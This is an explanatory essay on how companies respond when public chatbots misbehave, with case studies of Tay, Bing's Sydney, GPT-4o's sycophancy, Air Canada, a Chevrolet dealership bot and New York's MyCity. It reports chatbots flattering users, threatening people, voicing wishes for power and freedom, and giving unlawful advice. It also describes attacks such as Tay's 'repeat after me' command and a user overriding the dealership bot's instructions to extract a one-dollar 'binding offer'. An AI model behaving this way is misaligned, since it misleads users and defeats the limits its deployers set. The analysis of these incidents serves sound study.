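# Why firms withdraw, patch or defend a chatbot that misbehaves in public

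## What can a firm do when its chatbot misbehaves in public?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary writing. Most public chatbots now run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever a user types in a plausible and useful way. Airlines, car dealers and city governments put such chatbots on their websites, and the companies that train the models offer their own to hundreds of millions of people. Because a model generates a new answer each time, nobody can review all its answers before release. Some failures, such as insults, invented company policies and advice to break the law, therefore come to light only in public use.

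An organisation whose chatbot misbehaves in public can withdraw, patch or defend it. Withdrawing means making all of the chatbot or the failing part unavailable, temporarily or permanently. Patching means changing its behaviour while people continue to use it. Defending means leaving it largely unchanged while denying fault, blaming users or calling the errors acceptable. Microsoft withdrew Tay, its Twitter chatbot, in 2016 and patched its Bing chatbot in 2023. Air Canada, a Chevrolet dealership in California and New York City later faced the same choice. How much choice a firm has depends on what its chatbot consists of and who controls each part.

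### The layers of a deployed chatbot

Several components sit between a trained model and the user's screen, and a firm can change some in minutes and others only over months. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, a guide for companies that rent models through its cloud, describes four layers: the model, a safety system that screens text, the application with its instructions and design, and the information users receive about the chatbot's limits.

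The deepest layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Training a large model from scratch takes months, so no firm does it to fix one fault. Developers instead use fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is updated. Engineers first train the base model on a broad set of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The effects of a new mix of signals are hard to predict. In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the resulting version of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

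Fine-tuning can remove the cause of a fault, but the fix may come too late for the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. Several of the company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins, and engineers traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored such words too highly. By the time they removed the signal, the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training. It had the same habit, so OpenAI added a written instruction against mentioning goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

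A rollback, which replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one, is much faster, but it helps only if the earlier version behaved better. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o for everyone without disrupting the service. Users also lose whatever the newer version did well.

A firm can act even faster by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began the rollback on the Monday. Even a small edit can have effects well beyond the fault it is meant to fix. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to make its coding tool less wordy by adding a line that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no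 harm, but after release the models did 3% worse on one of a broader set of tests. Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it.

Many customer-service chatbots also search a store of documents, such as fare rules or city web pages, and pass what they find to the model along with the user's question. A firm can correct these documents without changing the model. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Fails, What Works?* that answering from documents depends heavily on their quality, coverage and timeliness. Even when a page is correct, the model can misreport it.

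Filters check what users type and what the model writes. Microsoft advises its customers to build ways to block harmful prompts and responses as close to real time as possible, and to prepare fixed replies for sensitive questions. A filter doesn't change the model's tendencies, so a reworded request may still get past it. A broad filter will also block some harmless questions.

Usage limits are less targeted. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed plan for how developers should handle incidents, lists caps on the number of prompts, bans on particular users, a shorter span of text for the model to take into account, and forced restarts after a set number of exchanges. A firm can apply most of these quickly without knowing why the model fails, but they also affect users who had no trouble. Finally, the firm can change the interface by hiding a feature, adding a warning or removing the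 chat window from the page.

Ordinary tests may not reveal how much damage a patch does elsewhere. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tried to reduce toxic output with a small learned prefix. On Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of toxic responses fell from 85.8% to 23.3%, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell by only 0.1 points. On another model, Aya-23, toxicity almost vanished but the MMLU score fell by about seven points. Even a small drop on MMLU can hide a larger loss closer to the fault. *PatchBench* (2026) examined methods that steer a model's internal activity, and tested them on harmless questions similar to those involved in the fault. One method lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 0.07 points on MMLU and by 26.3 points on those harmless questions. Side effects also need not resemble the original fault. In *Automatically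 Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a technique for rewriting particular facts inside a model also made it more likely to endorse harmful actions. The *PatchBench* models are far smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots, so the figures may not carry over, but the first tests of Anthropic's length limit also missed the harm it did.

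### Hosted models and published weights

All of this assumes the firm still holds the model. A hosted model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud provider, which receive each user's message and send back the reply. All users share the same few versions, so one change on the servers reaches everyone, usually within a day, without anyone having to install anything.

Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people can then run and modify the model on their own computers and more easily remove its safeguards, and that the developer cannot recall it. The developer can release a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

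Google ran into this limit in the autumn of 2025 with Gemma, a family of small models with published weights. Gemma had fabricated criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a United States senator. Google removed it from AI Studio, a website where people can try out its models, but Android Authority reported that developers could still reach it through Google's programming interface. Google also had no control over copies that people had already downloaded. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), from the senator's office, complains that developers had built the same weights into hundreds of other applications, and is right that removing Gemma from one website did not affect those.

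### Developers, vendors and deployers

Often no single organisation controls every layer. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers the chatbot to its own customers or citizens. Sometimes a vendor between them builds a chatbot product on the developer's model and sells it to many deployers. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. New York City, by contrast, built its MyCity chatbot with an outside company, Nuvalence, and ran it on Microsoft's AI service.

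Only the developer can retrain or roll back a hosted model, and it can also cut off a customer's access. A vendor typically writes the system prompt, connects the documents and adds its own filters, so it can patch the product for all its clients at once or switch it off for one. The deployer usually supplies the documents and the notices on the page. It may be unable to alter the model, but it can nearly always take the chatbot off its own website. These arrangements vary by contract. For example, a deployer with capable engineers may rent a model directly and do the vendor's work itself.

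*Position is Power* (2025) describes a similar hierarchy for instructions, published by OpenAI, in which the developer's instructions override the deployer's, and the deployer's override the user's. A car dealer that deploys the model can tell it to talk only about cars, but cannot remove OpenAI's limits. The dealer also cannot fix a fault in the model itself, only mask it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks, such as reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to address once, in the model, than through overlapping safeguards in every product built on it.

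Divided control also makes faults harder to find. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each party generally sees only the components it manages, while the fault may lie in how several components interact. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, likewise find that AI supply chains lack the separable parts that let a manufacturer isolate a defect and replace the faulty part. A deployer may not know whether its chatbot is misbehaving because of its own web page, the vendor's prompt or the developer's model, and removing the chatbot is the only remedy that works without identifying the cause.

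### How the three responses combine

Meta withdrew the public version of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o counts as a patch because ChatGPT stayed available throughout. Air Canada defended its chatbot by telling a tribunal that the airline was not liable for the bot's wrong advice about refunds.

Most responses mix withdrawal, patching and defence. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents of all kinds and used a language model to sort the reactions described in them. The 6,893 articles that mentioned any reaction received 23,994 labels, or about three and a half each. Some of those labels stand for lawsuits and government investigations, so the average overstates how many things the firms themselves did. But restrictions on a system and formal denials of responsibility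 each came up often enough to need their own category.

A firm can withdraw one feature and keep the product, as OpenAI did when it retired ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Google partly withdrew Gemma and also defended it. It closed one way to access the model and said, in a statement VentureBeat quoted, that Gemma models were never meant for consumers or for factual assistance.

Responses also change over time. In 2024 New York's mayor publicly defended the MyCity chatbot while officials changed its answers, and in 2026 his successor's administration took it down, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported.

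A disclaimer is a defence rather than a patch, because it changes what users are told but not how the chatbot behaves. After the first reports of bad advice, the MyCity page warned visitors not to treat the chatbot's answers as professional advice. Reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Microsoft recommends warnings because they can discourage people from relying too heavily on a model's output, but a business owner who overlooks the warning gets the same wrong answer as before.

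### Whose standard?

Whether a chatbot has misbehaved depends on the standard applied, and the parties may not share one. Illegal advice is easier to judge than tone because the law supplies the test. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the flattering version of GPT-4o broke the company's published rules for its models. Yet the small group of users who tried that version before its release had liked it, which is largely why OpenAI released it. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

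In the Gemma dispute, Google and Blackburn agreed that the allegations were false but disagreed about what kind of wrong they were. Google called them hallucinations, the usual term for a model's fabrications, and treated them as a known weakness of all such models. Blackburn called them defamation and pointed out that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent accusations when given the same question. If fabrication is a property of the whole technology, a warning and a narrower audience may seem enough, but a firm ought to fix or remove a product that defames people.

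### Five cases from 2016 to 2026

| Chatbot | Date of failure | What went wrong | Who controlled it | First response | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | March 2016 | Racist and abusive posts on Twitter | Microsoft, as developer and deployer | Withdrawal within 16 hours | Permanent withdrawal |
| Bing chatbot | February 2023 | Hostile and threatening replies, declarations of love | Microsoft, on an OpenAI model | Patch: a cap on the length of conversations | Product kept, cap relaxed, later renamed Copilot |
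| Air Canada | November 2022 | Wrong advice about a bereavement refund | Air Canada, as deployer | Defence: no refund, liability denied | Tribunal order to pay, February 2024; chatbot reportedly gone from the website by then |
| Chevrolet dealership | December 2023 | "Agreement" to sell a car for one dollar | The dealership, through the vendor Fullpath, on an OpenAI model | Withdrawal from the dealership's website | No sale; vendor's product still in use at other dealers |
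| MyCity | March 2024 (first press reports) | Advice to businesses to break the law | New York City, with Nuvalence, on Microsoft's AI service | Defence with disclaimers and patches | Withdrawal by February 4, 2026 |

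## Why did Microsoft withdraw Tay but patch Bing?

Microsoft offered both Tay and the Bing chatbot under its own name and could have taken either offline at once. It withdrew Tay within a day but kept Bing running through a week of alarming headlines. Because both cases involve the same firm, some differences, such as industry and nationality, are removed, but many others remain because the failures were seven years apart.

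### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay on the morning of March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The company aimed the bot at Americans aged 18 to 24 and had it imitate the speech of a 19-year-old American woman. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes Microsoft's pitch that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

The idea for Tay came from China, where Microsoft had run a similar chatbot called XiaoIce since 2014. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that the company wanted to see whether such a bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". China was a poor guide, Vanian (2016) explained in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, because XiaoIce had learned its language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have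 stopped anyone who fed it abuse. Even so, in 2017 XiaoIce, also called XiaoBing, disappeared from a chat app run by the Chinese firm Tencent after it told a user that its "China dream" was to go to America, Fortune (2017) reported.

The software blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) used posts on the anonymous message board 4chan to reconstruct how users steered Tay. A thread about the bot opened there at 11:00 on launch day. For nearly six hours people provoked Tay more or less at random, with little lasting effect. At about 16:50 one user stumbled on an undocumented command, "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever words came next. Five minutes later another user published instructions on 4chan.

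Tay went on to deny the Holocaust, praise Hitler, blame George W. Bush for the September 11 attacks and call the game developer Zoë Quinn a "whore". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that many of the nastiest of the bot's more than 96,000 tweets were copies of what users had dictated, but others were not. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". Within 15 hours it had both called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism.

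It is unclear how much of this Tay learned from its users. Many press accounts described a bot that had learned racism from Twitter. The Exploring Possibility Space blogger at first agreed that phrases users dictated had entered Tay's vocabulary, then withdrew the claim after finding no sign that the bot reused them later. The answer affects how hard Tay was to repair, because engineers can easily delete a command but would have more trouble removing habits learned over thousands of conversations.

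Just after midnight Tay signed off with a tweet about needing sleep, and Microsoft began deleting the worst posts. The company's explanation changed over the next two days. In its first statement, on Thursday, Microsoft called some of Tay's replies inappropriate, linked them to the way some people were talking to the bot, and promised "some adjustments". Later that day a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016). The 4chan posts support that description of the evening, after the instructions appeared, but are much weaker evidence for coordination in the hours before. When The Daily Dot asked why Microsoft had not blocked abusive language, the company declined to answer.

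On Friday Lee apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and he accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values".

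Tay reappeared five days later, on March 30. It tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop. It repeated "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second and flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*. Microsoft made the account private. It said it had activated Tay inadvertently during testing and would keep the bot offline while adjustments continued, but it never brought Tay back.

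Microsoft's next English-language chatbot after Tay, Zo, had instructions to avoid politics and religion, but in 2017 it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". This time Microsoft patched the bot. Neowin reported that the company said such replies were rare, had taken steps to prevent them, and remained happy with Zo's progress.

### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced the new Bing, which added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to the company's search engine. Microsoft gave access to a limited group of testers while others joined a waiting list. The company had code-named the chatbot Sydney during development, and the name had leaked along with the chatbot's operating instructions. People soon used the name for the character that emerged when users drew the chatbot into long personal conversations.

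The best-known of these took place on the evening of February 14. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes two hours of chat that began with ordinary questions. Roose, a New York Times columnist, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own. It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose pressed further, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and a safety filter deleted the message. After about an hour, the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for Roose and insisted that his marriage was unhappy. When Roose changed the subject to garden rakes, it gave sensible shopping advice, then returned to declaring its love.

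Other testers also had disturbing exchanges. Prakash (2023) recounted in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after one user turned out to be a Washington Post journalist. It also threatened people with harm and lawsuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

At first Microsoft mostly defended the product. On February 15, the day before Roose's column appeared, it published *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing. The company reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, but said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested two causes: long sessions could confuse the model about which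 question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company expected most people would never see the problem, and it was only considering a tool for starting a conversation afresh.

Microsoft patched Bing on Friday, February 17, the day after Roose's column, by limiting users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty conversation. Bing had no turn limits at launch.

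Clearing the conversation helps because the software gives the model all the earlier messages each time the user writes, and the model continues the whole text. If that text already contains an hour of confessions and dark wishes, another confession fits well, so strange replies make further strange replies more likely. Roose suspected that his own questions had also made them more likely. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages but doesn't change the model, so its replies may become strange again.

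Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The new limit affected far more than that 1%. A company spokesperson told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, so about 10% had 15 or more. All of those would have exceeded the limit, even if the figure counts both questions and replies.

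The chatbot also stopped discussing itself, a change Microsoft's announcement did not mention. Tom's Hardware found that it answered personal questions by saying it preferred not to continue the conversation. It gave this reply to "Who is Sydney?" but also to "How are you?" and "What is Bing Chat?"

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later said in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that engineers had fixed the problem in 24 hours. That is about right counting from Roose's column on Thursday. But Roose had the conversation on Tuesday, and by Wednesday Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, was discussing it with him. Microsoft said it had updated the service several times, so it may have made smaller repairs in between.

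Users soon asked for longer chats, partly because the limit made it harder to search. On February 21 Microsoft raised the limit to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, then to 100 per day three days later. It also announced that ordinary searches would stop counting towards the daily total. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, Microsoft then made a more precise repair by tagging text so that the model could better distinguish the user's words, search results and its own earlier replies. This addressed the confusion the company had described in its first post, and sessions grew to 8 turns at about the same time. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported a later increase to 15 turns per session and 150 per day.

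Microsoft also let users choose a tone. "Precise" gave short answers focused on search, "Creative" gave longer and chattier ones, and "Balanced" fell in between. Users who wanted a livelier chatbot could get some of the liveliness back without having to find prompts that drew it out.

For a while, though, the short sessions ruled out long research questions as well as long personal conversations, and the refusals removed most of the chatbot's personality. Lesley Stahl, who interviewed Smith for CBS News, had found the chatbot frightening, but she also told him that it had been "loads of fun" before the patch and no longer was. Smith replied that it would be fun again once Microsoft had added more safety features.

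### Possible reasons for the difference

In its statements about Tay and Bing, Microsoft described what went wrong but did not explain why it withdrew one and patched the other. The cases differ in at least six ways that could account for the decision, and all six favour keeping Bing. Comparing the two therefore cannot show which difference mattered most, or whether several were needed together. Adding Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, to the comparison helps only a little.

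Microsoft treated Tay as a research experiment and Bing as a strategic product. On Tay's launch day, Fortune (2016) described Tay and XiaoIce as research projects that might never become products. Microsoft called Tay a "social and cultural experiment". In its launch post for Bing, Microsoft (2023) quoted chief executive Satya Nadella as saying that AI would change every kind of software, "starting with the largest category of all – search". The company had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's odd behaviour, pointed out that earlier chatbot mishaps had come from research projects, while this one was part of a major product launch.

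Microsoft could shut down Tay without giving up an established business, whereas shutting down Bing would have cast doubt on one of its largest bets. The labels "experiment" for Tay and "product" for Bing come largely from Microsoft, but it is an inference that this difference decided its response. Zo is slight evidence against that inference, because Microsoft patched it even though it was a conversational bot much like Tay and had nothing like Bing's commercial importance. But Zo's reported remarks were far milder than Tay's, so Microsoft had less reason to withdraw it.

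Rivalry with Google may explain why Microsoft patched Bing instead of withdrawing it. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, only days before Bing's launch, and many observers saw the new Bing as a threat to Google's search business. Withdrawing it after ten days would have given Google time to catch up. But competition was not new. *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*, a news agency report carried by NDTV, described Tay, too, as a setback in a race with Google and Facebook to build virtual agents. If rivalry made the difference, it must have been because far more money was at stake in 2023.

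No executive cited Google as a reason to keep Bing running. When Stahl asked why the benefits outweighed the risks, Smith talked about economic gains and a race with China. This is little evidence on whether competition with Google influenced the decision, since a company is unlikely to say publicly that it left a threatening chatbot online to stay ahead of a competitor.

Tay posted publicly on Twitter, so anyone there could read its insults, including the people it insulted. Bing's replies appeared only to the person who had asked for them, and that person could close the window, as Roose noted. Leaving Bing up while engineers worked on it therefore exposed fewer people to its output than leaving Tay up would have. The difference in bad publicity was smaller. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that screenshots of strange Bing chats were going around before he tried it, and the New York Times later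 published his whole transcript of about 10,000 words.

The waiting list also meant that Microsoft could present Bing's failures as results of a test. It said that it was testing Bing "in the open with a limited set of preview testers" to find unusual cases like these. The test was not small, as it covered more than 169 countries, but its participants had at least signed up for an unfinished product. Microsoft never said that it would have withdrawn Bing if the chats had been public, so the waiting list's role in its decision is an inference.

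**Hostile users and ordinary use.** This contrast comes most directly from Microsoft, which blamed an attack for Tay's posts and long conversations for Bing's replies. Attackers look for new weaknesses as soon as a firm fixes the old one, so Lee's condition for bringing Tay back, that Microsoft must first anticipate malicious intent, had no obvious end point. A chatbot that goes wrong mainly in long sessions is easier to contain because the firm can shorten them.

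People provoked both bots, though Tay also made some offensive remarks that nobody had dictated. Roose admitted pushing Bing "out of its comfort zone", and Smith told CBS News that the chatbot "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of prompting. Someone who provoked Bing changed one conversation, while the 4chan users shared a command that let anyone make Tay repeat their words in its public feed.

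Session limits were quick to apply, which helps explain why Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot online. But Tay may have had comparable fixes. Engineers could presumably have disabled the "repeat after me" command. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert quoted by Ingram, suggested blocking a list of terms, narrowing the range of replies or having people check Tay's posts for the first few days. Some controls of this kind already existed. The Exploring Possibility Space blogger found that Tay had a prepared response to questions about Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video-game world.

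These measures might have allowed Tay to return within days, and Microsoft at first intended to bring it back. Engineers may have found deeper faults, or managers may have decided after the looping tweets of March 30 that another attempt was not worth the embarrassment. Lee did not explain what the "critical oversight" was, so outsiders cannot tell how difficult the repair would have been. The availability of a quick fix better explains why Bing survived than why Tay never returned.

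Public expectations of chatbots changed between Tay and Bing. By February 2023 an estimated 100 million people had used ChatGPT, and many had seen a chatbot make things up or write something offensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also warned in December 2022 that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*). Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reports that during the Bing episode Altman argued for releasing such tools "while still somewhat broken". Some users also preferred a strange chatbot to a dull one, as the complaints about Bing's session limits show.

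None of this measures what the wider public would have accepted. The 71% approval figure came from people who had volunteered to try Bing, and it covered the AI-powered answers in general. But Microsoft cited the need to learn from public use much more boldly in 2023 than in 2016. Lee's 2016 statement that the company could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes" was part of an apology for a bot that was already offline. In 2023 Scott told Roose that their conversation was "part of the learning process" while the chatbot was still running, two days before Microsoft limited it.

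## Why did an airline, a car dealership and a city respond so differently?

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the technology behind Bing. Air Canada, Chevrolet of Watsonville and New York City do not develop AI models, and each could have removed its chatbot without hurting its main business. Yet only the dealership's chatbot came down quickly. Air Canada fought a bereaved passenger over less than C$900, and New York left its chatbot online for 22 months after reporters showed that it was advising businesses to break the law.

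### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) recounts that Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices Air Canada offers people who travel because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

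The chatbot's answer was wrong. It included a link to another page on the same website, where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada and learned that each flight would cost about C$380 at the bereavement rate, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on November 17, the day before flying home.

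Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept. Air Canada was thus willing to patch the chatbot for future customers, but it disputed whether it had to compensate someone who had already followed the bad advice.

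Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims cheaply and informally. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from the documents, without an oral hearing. He treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving people false or misleading information that harms them when they rely on it.

A claimant has to prove five things. First, the company must owe the customer a duty of care, and Rivers found that Air Canada did because it was selling Moffatt a service. Second, its statement must be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, which was hard to dispute because the airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot. Third, the company must have been negligent. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website, but Rivers held that customers had no reason to trust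 one part of the site more than another, or to check them against each other. Fourth, the customer must have reasonably relied on the statement, and Rivers found for the same reason that Moffatt had. Fifth, that reliance must have caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full price.

Rivers put the loss at C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and charges. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02. The award was probably C$10 too low, because the two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 and Rivers used C$1,630.36.

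Rivers wrote in the tribunal's decision that Air Canada had argued it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and had not explained why. He wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The case became famous for the separate-entity argument, and later accounts, among them *A Word of Caution*, a note by the Canadian law firm McMillan, attributed it to the airline itself. Air Canada's actual argument was in one respect bolder, since it would also have covered wrong advice from a human employee.

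The airline probably hadn't thought much about chatbots. Its written response denied "each and every" one of Moffatt's allegations in standard wording. It relied on the terms of its tariff, the document that sets out its fares and conditions, but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. An employee represented the airline. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024), an email discussion among law professors, offers a partial explanation. Daly pointed out that parties generally may not use lawyers at this tribunal, and that the employee may have had no legal training. Allan wondered whether the airline had borrowed its argument from rulings that Google is not responsible for defamatory search results.

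Air Canada's defence looks more like routine handling of a refund dispute than a decision to stand by a product. This is an inference, because the airline has not explained its reasoning in the case documents. It would make the defence easier to understand, since refusing one refund does an airline little harm unless the customer persists and the press notices. Lawyers at McMillan advised companies in similar disputes to "strongly consider settling", because a claim worth C$812.02 had made international news.

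Air Canada's chatbot may not have been a language model either. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. Lawyers at the firm McMillan thought it might have matched keywords in the question to prewritten replies, in which case the error could have been an inaccurate or outdated script. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, later updated his analysis of the case to cite a report in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine that the airline had not used AI to develop the chatbot. The timing fits, since Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

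If the chatbot's reply was scripted, many retellings are wrong to call it a hallucination. Air Canada would also have had little technical reason to withdraw the chatbot, because someone could have corrected the sentence in minutes. With a language model, correcting the source document might not have been enough to prevent the same error.

It is equally uncertain whether Air Canada withdrew the chatbot because of Moffatt. The chatbot was reportedly gone from the website by the time of the decision in February 2024, but Rivers mentions only the promised update. The airline could have removed it at any time in the year between that promise and the ruling, and for unrelated reasons, such as a change of supplier.

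### A Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar

Chevrolet of Watsonville had a sales chatbot from Fullpath, a vendor that built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and also supplied it to other dealers. In December 2023 people noticed that the chatbot would help with much more than buying a Chevrolet. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* describes screenshots in which it wrote code for the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In another long chat it appeared to recommend a Ford.

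A user, Chris Bakke, told the dealership's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The chatbot agreed and added the phrase. The model followed his instructions even though the dealer's and vendor's should have overridden them.

The dealership did not sell Bakke the car. He would have had a weak case in court, because judges generally ask whether a reasonable person would have taken an offer seriously, and Bakke himself had told the chatbot to call its offer binding. He had also lost nothing. Moffatt had asked an ordinary question and spent more than C$1,600 after reading the answer.

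Fullpath switched the chatbot off for the Watsonville dealership and restricted it for its other clients. The restrictions had begun by the Sunday, before The Autopian had published anything about the chatbot, when a reporter for the site could not get it to help with anything except getting a car. Fullpath then released an update that it said would identify pranksters and ban them automatically. When the reporter asked the chatbot at another dealer, John Elway Chevrolet, for an electric Blazer at one dollar, it refused. One refusal is weak evidence that more elaborate tricks would also have failed, and banning a user doesn't make the model harder to trick.

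At the same time, Fullpath defended its product. It told The Autopian that the chatbot served tens of thousands of shoppers a day, that anyone with time to spare could make a chatbot look silly, and that this was "not normal shopper behavior". It had counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat over the weekend and said it had "thwarted every attempt". That can be true only if hacking means trying to extract the dealership's data, which Fullpath said the chatbot had never shared, because at least one user got the chatbot to agree to an absurd price in an exchange that was widely seen. Fullpath also claimed, more modestly, that most of the attempts in its logs had failed. This is easier to believe, but nobody outside the company could check it.

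Blaming users was more reasonable in the dealership's case than in Air Canada's, because nobody who wanted to buy a car would have typed Bakke's instructions. But Fullpath could have expected a sales chatbot on a public website to attract jokers and people who wanted free access to ChatGPT, as some of the visitors apparently did.

Withdrawing the chatbot did little harm to either company. The dealership lost a chat window but still had its telephone and sales staff, and Fullpath kept its other clients. Leaving the chatbot up in Watsonville would have invited more screenshots, each of them bad advertising for a product Fullpath was trying to sell to other dealers. Neither company gave this as its reason, but it is hard to see what either would have gained by keeping the chatbot up.

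### New York's permanent beta test

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to give business owners reliable answers drawn from more than 2,000 city web pages. At the launch, Mayor Eric Adams called AI "a once-in-a-generation opportunity" to serve New Yorkers better.

On March 29, 2024, two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published the results of their tests of New York City's chatbot. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, the chatbot told reporters that businesses could take workers' tips or refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a form of government help with the rent. City or state rules forbid all three, with rare exceptions for vouchers.

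An Associated Press reporter found more errors the following week. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes answers suggesting that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. Another answer suggested that a restaurant could serve cheese bitten by a rat, as long as the restaurant assessed the damage and told customers.

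Most of these were questions a business owner might ask, and the reporters needed no tricks. But the answers varied. When Quartz asked the voucher question, the chatbot correctly answered that landlords must accept such tenants. An intermittent fault is harder to fix than a wrong sentence in a script, because an engineer who gets the right answer cannot tell whether the problem is gone. It also makes the chatbot easier to defend, since officials can truthfully say that many people have received good answers.

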